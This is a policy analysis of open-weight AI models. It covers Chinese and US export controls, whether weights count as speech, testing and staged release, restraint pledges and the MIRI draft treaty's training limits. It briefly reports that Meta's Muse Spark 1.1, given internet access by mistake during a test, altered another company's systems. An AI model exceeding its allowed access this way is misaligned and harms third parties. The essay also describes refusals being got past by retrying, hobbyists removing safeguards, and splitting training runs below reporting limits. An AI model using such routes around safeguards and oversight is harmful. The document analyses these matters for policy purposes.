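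A social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This suggests registration takes days rather than months. But the account did not name the models, and a state outlet has an interest in presenting the rule as easy to follow.

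The draft exempts models that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rule is final. The interim registration requirement also partly offsets this weakness. It does not prevent those releases, but officials should at least hear about them.

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and the ministry appears not to have published a final version by 20 November. Ding and Anderson still described the rule as a draft in mid-November. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm briefing posted on 20 November, treats the scope of the controls and the registration duty as unsettled. The previous revision of the catalogue went out for comment in January 2025 and became final that July, so a short delay does not suggest that the ministry has dropped the plan.

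### What Chinese developers have done

Around the same time, several Chinese companies became more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba announced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of their newest models and improved their defensive skills.

The draft may deserve some credit. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the ministry had been consulting large AI companies about export controls since at least July, so developers may have known roughly what was coming. The promised automatic licences also don't cover banned technology, so a company that wanted to publish a model would have good reason to keep it well outside the entry on malicious code.

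But the companies had other reasons. In October CrowdStrike linked a DeepSeek model to attacks in 14 countries, and no rival would want its own model used that way. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. Z.AI had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August, two months before the draft appeared.

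Alibaba's decision is even harder to attribute to the draft. Companies had a small incentive to keep weights private, because offering a model only through an API would avoid an export licence. But the ministry promised automatic licences for open releases, and the exemption for public technology rewarded companies that published early. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep customers on its own cloud, and it had withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025, more than a year before the draft.

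Alibaba's choice is the more effective restriction, whatever caused it, because people cannot modify a model they cannot download. Tencent and Moonshot have only made misuse harder, by an amount outsiders have not measured. All three companies could decide differently about their next models.

### Why US export law exempts published files

The Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules, do not apply to most published information and software. Something counts as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as a file on an open website. An American company therefore generally needs no export licence to post a model's weights publicly on Hugging Face, even though people in China can download them minutes later. If the company instead sent the file privately to one Chinese customer, the regulations would apply.

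The exemption for published material has sensible origins, though it looks perverse. Denying a foreign buyer something that anyone can download achieves little, and scientists need to discuss their work without checking every reader's nationality. In 1985 President Reagan made it government policy to leave the results of basic research unrestricted as far as possible. The exemption also helps the government avoid a constitutional dispute about licensing publications.

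One exception to the exemption, in effect since 2020, is for gun-making files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a similar machine. The regulations apply to these files even after someone posts them online. The Commerce Department could try to write a comparable exception for weights, since they also make a machine do something. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a language model has thousands of functions rather than one obvious one.

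The Biden administration exempted open-weight models from the export controls in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 because the Commerce Department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese translation of the rule by the government think tank 赛迪智库, describes the control as covering certain advanced closed-weight models with both civilian and military uses.

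The rule also did not restrict closed models weaker than the best open one, so each advance in open models would have freed some closed models from restriction. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The US government therefore never learned from the rule whether it could control weights in practice. The rule would not have stopped a company from publishing them anyway.

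### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government has used export law to stop people using AI models, but those models were closed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

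Anthropic could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled. It had never published the weights, so the exemption for published information did not apply. The legal doubt was whether using a hosted model is an export at all, since a customer abroad receives text and not the model. China's Commerce Ministry takes the opposite view in its own proposal, that API access does not count as exporting the model.

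If Meta had already published an equally capable model, the same letter would have had no effect on the downloaded copies. A letter sent the day before publication might have worked, because the weights would still have been private. Meta could then have argued that the regulations let companies publish without asking permission, and that the government was restraining Meta's speech.

### Are weights speech?

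The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very difficult for the government to require permission before publication, which lawyers call prior restraint. The best-known case involving software is Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated the program as a weapon and told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995.

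In 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. They found the licensing system unlawful because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without a firm deadline for a final decision or proper review by a court.

Bernstein is a weak precedent for treating weights as speech, though people who hold that view often rely on it. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code and said that much other software was not expressive. A programmer can read source code and learn how it works, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights.

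Junger v. Daley, the 2000 appeals ruling that the First Amendment protects source code, still stands. But the court also accepted that the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough interest. In 2001 another court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but they upheld the order because it targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

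An American developer could argue that releasing weights is publishing research, since other scientists study them to learn how models work. It could add that a model's answers reflect many choices its developers made. The government would reply that it objected only to what the weights let people do, such as build a weapon. This reply would be much more convincing if tests had shown that the model could help people do that than if the model were merely large.

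*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. A licensing body must decide quickly, and to stop a publication it must go to court promptly and prove its case.

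A licensing law for weights could follow the same pattern. It might give the government 30 days to test a model and, if officials objected, a short additional period to obtain a court order. The law would also need a precise standard. A test like China's top-ten ranking, which does not name the rankings to be used and leaves the list of measures open-ended, would give officials the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in Bernstein.

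A US ban on foreign models would also raise a First Amendment question. Alibaba has no First Amendment rights when it publishes from China, but Americans have some right to receive what foreigners publish. The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965 when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Americans who modify Qwen would probably cite that case.

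### The case for leaving open weights alone

The US debate became more urgent in mid-2026, when some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models. More than 70 companies signed a July letter against prohibiting open weights, according to CBS News. The signatories argued that defenders need capable models, and that openness increases transparency and lets people find and fix vulnerabilities.

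Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the summer's attack, which is a good example of the defence argument. An open model also keeps working if its provider goes out of business or a government orders an overnight shutdown, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

Governments could meet part of this need without letting everyone download the strongest models. Anthropic has offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. But somebody has to choose the organisations, and a small hospital in Indonesia is unlikely to be chosen, even though it may need the help more than a large American bank does.

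The argument from transparency is strong as far as testing goes. Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission, repeat each other's experiments and publish unfavorable results. Fixing the flaws they find is harder, because someone who wants a model for crime will keep the faulty version. Amodei's doubt that open weights make safeguards easier to develop seems reasonable on this point.

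Most of the people in this argument have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and Anthropic competes with free models. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't make the small defender's problem less real.

### The case for testing or staged release

People who oppose banning open models can still disagree about whether developers should test them before publication. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees with the companies that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but he objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open models.

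MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's mistake gave version 1.1, a closed model, access to the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He sees no reason why the decision to publish should exempt the newer model from the tests the older one faced. This is persuasive, and if anything the open version needs more careful testing, because Meta could not correct it after release.

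Critics reply that testing is pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards. Testers can address this objection by removing the model's refusals before they test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. That answer is weaker because the provider of a closed model can inspect the fine-tuning data and close the account.

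MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the test. The journalist Tony Peng, whom he quotes, argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies while everyone else downloaded the weights. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and says most people would still need a site such as Hugging Face or a commercial cloud service, both of which US law can reach. He is probably right about ordinary users and about models too large for a personal computer. For a model that fits on a laptop, one copy shared directly between users would be enough to get around the ban. A ban would therefore work much better if the test came before publication.

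A milder option is staged release, in which the developer first offers a model through an API, watches how people misuse it and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming happens. Meta had offered Muse Spark 1.1 through an API for nearly four weeks when it disclosed the breach. Meta could still restrict or withdraw that version, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights at launch.

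OpenAI used this method in 2019 for GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use for disinformation. It released the model in four sizes over nine months. Two computer scientists published their own reconstruction of the largest version in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Few people could reconstruct a leading model today, because training one costs much more than it used to. The more likely problem is that another company releases an equally capable model during the delay. If Meta waited six months and Alibaba released a comparable model in the second month, the wait would delay people who modify models by two months at most. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to require safety testing for any model sold there, including Chinese ones, and to use that requirement as leverage in talks with Beijing. But access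 to the US market matters less to a developer that gives its weights away than to one that sells a service. China would also want assurance that American companies were waiting.

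## Which restraint pledges hold up when anyone can modify a released model?

Any agreement to wait depends on whether each government can keep its promise and whether the others would notice if it didn't. Both depend on what the promise covers. A government could promise to limit large training runs, not to develop named capabilities, not to publish weights, not to run models without safeguards, or to restrict only what its own agencies use.

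The table shows whether each pledge holds up when a private party modifies a model without help from any government. The assumption is that the state guarantees the conduct of its own agencies and promises reasonable care over everyone else.

| Pledge | Can a modifier defeat its purpose? | Is the state in breach if one does? | Could another state tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training runs above a set size | Yes, with enough chips, by training weights that are already public | Only if it failed to look for large runs on its territory | Usually, for large data centres |
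| No development of a named capability | Often, if a released model already comes close to it | Only if it ignored a project it should have known about | Only by testing the model |
| No publication of weights | Not for a model that stays private | Only if it let a company publish or neglected security | Yes, in most cases |
| No running of models without safeguards | Yes, easily | Only if it ignored services that operate openly | For public services, but not for private computers |
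| No use by the state itself | No, though a modifier can supply the model | No, unless the state then uses the model | Rarely |

### Use, safeguards, publication and named capabilities

People who modify released models do the least damage to a pledge about a state's own use of AI. If Poland promised that its armed forces would never let an AI model launch a cyberattack without human approval, the hobbyist's altered Heron would not change what Polish officers may do. The weakness of such a pledge is that it is hard to verify. Foreign governments cannot see what runs on a military network, and outsiders learned about ChatBIT only because its makers published a paper.

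A promise that nobody in the country will run a model without safeguards is almost impossible to keep, because any user can break it at home without the government finding out. Many open-weight models also have weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks set by the UK government's AI Security Institute, but the testers got past this by trying again, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A government could keep a narrower promise that covers only companies offering AI to the public, and other governments could check it by sending test questions to those companies' services.

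Publication is the easiest of the five to check, because other governments can see what a company has posted. People also cannot modify a model they do not have. But as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and the same is true of countries. An anonymous leak would be harder to trace. Investigators abroad would not have the original weights, but they could compare the leaked model's answers with those of the company's paid service.

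A pledge not to develop a named capability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, is harder to define and to check. A company that trains a released model to write better software may also make it better at finding flaws in software, even if it doesn't intend to. Other governments can find out whether a model has the capability only by testing it, which they can't do if the company keeps the model secret. British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were public, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

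### How much later training can add

A limit on the size of training runs is meant to stop anyone from building a more capable model. Large runs are easier to find than most AI work because they need thousands of expensive chips. Just removing a model's refusals does not defeat the limit's purpose, because it adds no ability. The difficulty comes from people who train a published model much further.

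Cursor, an American company that makes AI software for programmers, has done this on a large scale. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task several times, and the training system scores each attempt and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely.

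Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test of programming ability, 37 per cent higher than the company's previous model scored, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The comparison does not isolate what Cursor added to Kimi K2.5, but two other results in the report are more informative.

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. If so, its average score should rise while its best score over many attempts stays about the same. Cursor found that both rose, which suggests the model had learned to solve some problems it could not solve before. The company also gave a smaller Qwen model three amounts of extra pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had learned to predict code better also did better after reinforcement learning. This suggests the gains depend partly on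 computing power, which a pledge can limit.

Composer 2.5, a later model built from the same Kimi weights, matched Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on two programming tests, according to The Decoder. Both closed models came out in April 2026, less than three months after Kimi K2.5. Cursor designed one of the two tests, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third among coding agents. These results concern programming, which Cursor trained the model to do, and are not evidence that it caught up in biology or anything else.

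Cursor says that 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's computing budget went on the additional training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5. If that original training was the other 15 per cent, Cursor used about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly six times as many as Moonshot. Cursor would then be one of the few modifiers to pass the EU's one-third threshold, with about 17 times the computation required. This estimate does not hold if the 85 per cent refers only to Cursor's own spending.

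Developers' updates to their own models are also evidence that further training can improve a released model. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Z.AI's GLM-5 scored 146.6 in February 2026 and GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April. Moonshot went from 148.2 with Kimi K2.5 to 151.6 with K2.6 in under three months. The names suggest that each update used the same base model as its predecessor, though the scores can't prove it. Each gain is about two-fifths of the average gap between the best open and closed models, although the margins of error overlap. Another company with similar staff and chips could probably have made comparable gains from the published weights.

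### The MIRI draft treaty

A pledge that counted only training from scratch would miss all later training of a released model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a way to count this later training. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty covers later training in much more detail than most proposals for a worldwide limit on training compute. Such proposals date back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

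The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. It treats any training of a model that existed before the treaty as "post-training", and would ban such runs above 10²³ operations. Anyone planning a run of more than 10²² operations would have to report it and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people using weights that are already public, but think governments can prevent large modifications. Under their draft, people could keep running Kimi K2.5, although its original training was almost six times the new limit. Training it further as heavily as Cursor seems to have done would be illegal, because that would be about 330 times the limit for later training.

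Under the draft, small modifications would continue much as they do now. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens uses about 1/240 of the computing power at which the modifier would have to report it. The Polish hobbyist could train Heron on 55 billion tokens without having to report it. The draft would therefore not stop people from removing safeguards, though it isn't intended to.

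To find illegal runs, governments would require every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full rated speed, they could perform 10²² operations in about a week. At a more realistic 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, they would take 18 days. Someone with a legal cluster could therefore break the 10²³ limit in secret, but it would take about six months to reach it.

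Modifiers could divide the work, as they could under the EU's one-third rule, because the limits apply to each run. Ten people who each used just under 10²² operations would together use nearly 10²³ and never have to report anything. A stricter rule could add up all the training since the treaty began, but modifiers would then need to know a model's full history.

Improvements in training methods would weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in two years a run of 10²³ operations could achieve what takes 9 × 10²³ today. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

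Whether a state would be in breach depends on which clause a modifier has violated. Each member "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence, which reads like a guarantee that it won't happen. Members must also not permit training runs above the limits, and must report and halt any they discover. A government that found a secret run and promptly stopped it could reasonably argue that it had kept its promise on training.

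Other governments would have a fair chance of detecting a large violation of a training limit. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is running an old one for a dangerous purpose. The main weakness of a training limit is that if a released model can already do serious harm, governments would also have to control how people run it, and they have no practical way to do that on private computers.

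### How long one country's safeguards hold

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, AISI put the lag for hacking at four to seven months. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

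Suppose American developers build models with a new level of hacking ability on 1 January 2027 and keep them closed, with strong safeguards, while developers elsewhere continue to publish weights. If the current lag holds, an equally capable open model will appear between May and August. People could remove its refusals within days, so the American safeguards would hold the capability back for about four to seven months.

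This estimate assumes that the first foreign developer to reach that level publishes its model at once and that users can afford to run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate finding, from August 2025, that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year or less. Home users might therefore have to wait until late 2027.

The delay could be longer after a sudden advance. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the index used for the comparison. The lag measures how long ago closed models passed a level that open models have now reached, so it does not show how long open models will take to reach today's best. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the unusually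 large gains in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI put the hacking lag at six to seven months.

A pledge also accounts for the whole delay only if the American companies would otherwise have published the weights immediately. Many would have kept their best models closed anyway because they make money by selling access.

### If every major releaser stopped

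If the United States, China and Europe all stopped publishing new weights, people who modify models would have to wait for a developer in another country to publish some. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted AI development together, the next closest developer would take "a couple of years" to catch up. If only the United States halted, they estimate a delay of about six months, which is close to the measured lag.

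A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the new capability takes 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, and the best remaining developer can use only 5.8 × 10²⁴, the amount Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. That developer can match the capability once training becomes about 11 times more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, this takes 2.2 years (log 11.4 ÷ log 3). If efficiency instead rises ninefold every year, because developers can train on the answers of closed models, it takes about 13 months.

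Even the estimate of 13 months may be too long. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, apparently with about a tenth of the computing power. The estimate assumes that the remaining developers are less skilled than Moonshot, or learn less from the leading companies. Training on other models' answers has limits, and The Decoder suggests that reliance on it may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at the hardest hacking tasks.

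Existing weights are a bigger problem for this scenario. A company could spend heavily to train Kimi K3 in one skill and then publish the result. Cursor's experience with programming suggests this could take months rather than years. Stopping new releases would therefore achieve the longer delay only if governments also limited large modifications.

| What governments do | Estimated delay before modifiers have the capability | Main assumption |
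|---|---|---|
| One country holds back its models | 4 to 7 months | The current lag continues |
| All major releasers stop, with no limit on later training | Possibly under a year for a single skill | A well-funded modifier trains existing weights and publishes the result |
| All major releasers stop and limit later training | 1 to 2 years | Nobody leaks weights, and the remaining developers have far fewer chips |

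### China's control over developers and America's speech protections

China's government can probably keep a promise about its companies' future releases more easily than the US government can. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft export catalogue as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models but is not doing so now. American officials who tried to stop a release would probably have to defend the decision in court.

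China loses this advantage once modifiers abroad have the weights. Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using the hosting company Fireworks. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot called this an authorised commercial partnership and said it loves to support this kind of open development. Beijing could have told Moonshot to refuse the partnership, but the weights were already public.

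Tight control also gives China fewer excuses. If Alibaba published a model that Beijing had promised to hold back, few governments would believe that Beijing had been unable to stop it. But outsiders would find it harder to check China's promises about secret work. The MIRI draft relies partly on interviews with researchers and on whistle-blowers, who take a much greater risk in a country without independent courts or a free press.

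The First Amendment weakens an American promise to keep weights private or to restrict AI research. Such restrictions have a precedent in nuclear secrecy, though. Under a 1946 US law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law was constitutional.

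Speech protections matter much less for a limit on training runs, because using thousands of chips is not in itself publishing anything, and they hardly affect a promise about what government agencies use. Congress has also passed laws to make American companies comply with treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. A change of president may be a greater threat to an American pledge than the courts, as the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests. A law passed by Congress would be harder to reverse.

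A licensing rule for weights would probably face a lower legal barrier in the EU than in the United States, because European human rights law protects expression but allows proportionate restrictions for public safety. However, few people who modify models now choose European base models, so an EU promise to hold those models back would have little effect.

### Is an incomplete pledge worthless?

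Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. He told Hall that once such models are freely available, malicious people elsewhere can probably get comparable ones whatever American developers do. He is right if a pledge is meant to deny them a capability permanently, because no single country's pledge can do that while other countries publish such models.

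A pledge can still be worth making for the delay it brings. Suppose, as an invented rate, that organisations fix a tenth of their remaining security weaknesses each month. After four months 66 per cent would remain, after seven months 48 per cent, and after two years 8 per cent. New software brings new weaknesses, but a delay of a few months could still prevent many attacks if defenders use the time well.

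Restraint pledges may not hold up when anyone can modify a released model. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This cost about $1,000 for each of the six releases tested. A long delay does little good if the people who maintain and use software take weeks to install fixes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent for incomplete control. It generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. But each of those countries had to build its own weapons, whereas one published model can supply everyone. Incomplete control is therefore more useful against harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, than against a catastrophe that one user could cause.

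As Stoica points out, holding back weights also leaves the most powerful systems with a few companies. A government's pledge to restrain its own use of AI avoids this problem. The pledge also remains valuable however others modify released models, because there is one fewer dangerous user when a government refrains from using a dangerous model.

### Are modifiers too weak to matter?

People who want pledges to concentrate on leading developers could argue the opposite, that modifiers are too weak to matter. Most people who publish models with the safeguards removed have only suppressed refusals or done a little fine-tuning, and they have nothing like the chips needed to build a leading model. Government testers also found that the best open-weight models were well behind the newest closed ones at hacking. CAISI, the American testing body, found this for GLM-5.2, and both CAISI and its British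 counterpart found it for Kimi K3.

This describes hobbyists well, but some modifiers are large companies. Cursor probably used more computing power on Composer 2.5 than Moonshot used on the original model. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. A pledge that exempted all modifiers would have exempted Cursor while it became a serious developer.

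So far, the modifiers with the most computing power have had good commercial reasons not to publish their best work. Cursor offers Composer only through its own software, so hobbyists cannot download it and remove its safeguards. They could do this to a heavily trained model if a well-funded company or a government published one. A pledge to limit large modifications would cover a company like Cursor, but not the thousand or so accounts known to publish models with their safeguards removed.

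The people behind those accounts can undermine a promise about safeguards without improving a model, because the original developer has already made it capable. A government could reasonably ignore hobbyists when it sets a limit on training runs, but it would be a mistake to ignore them when deciding whether a model is safe to publish.
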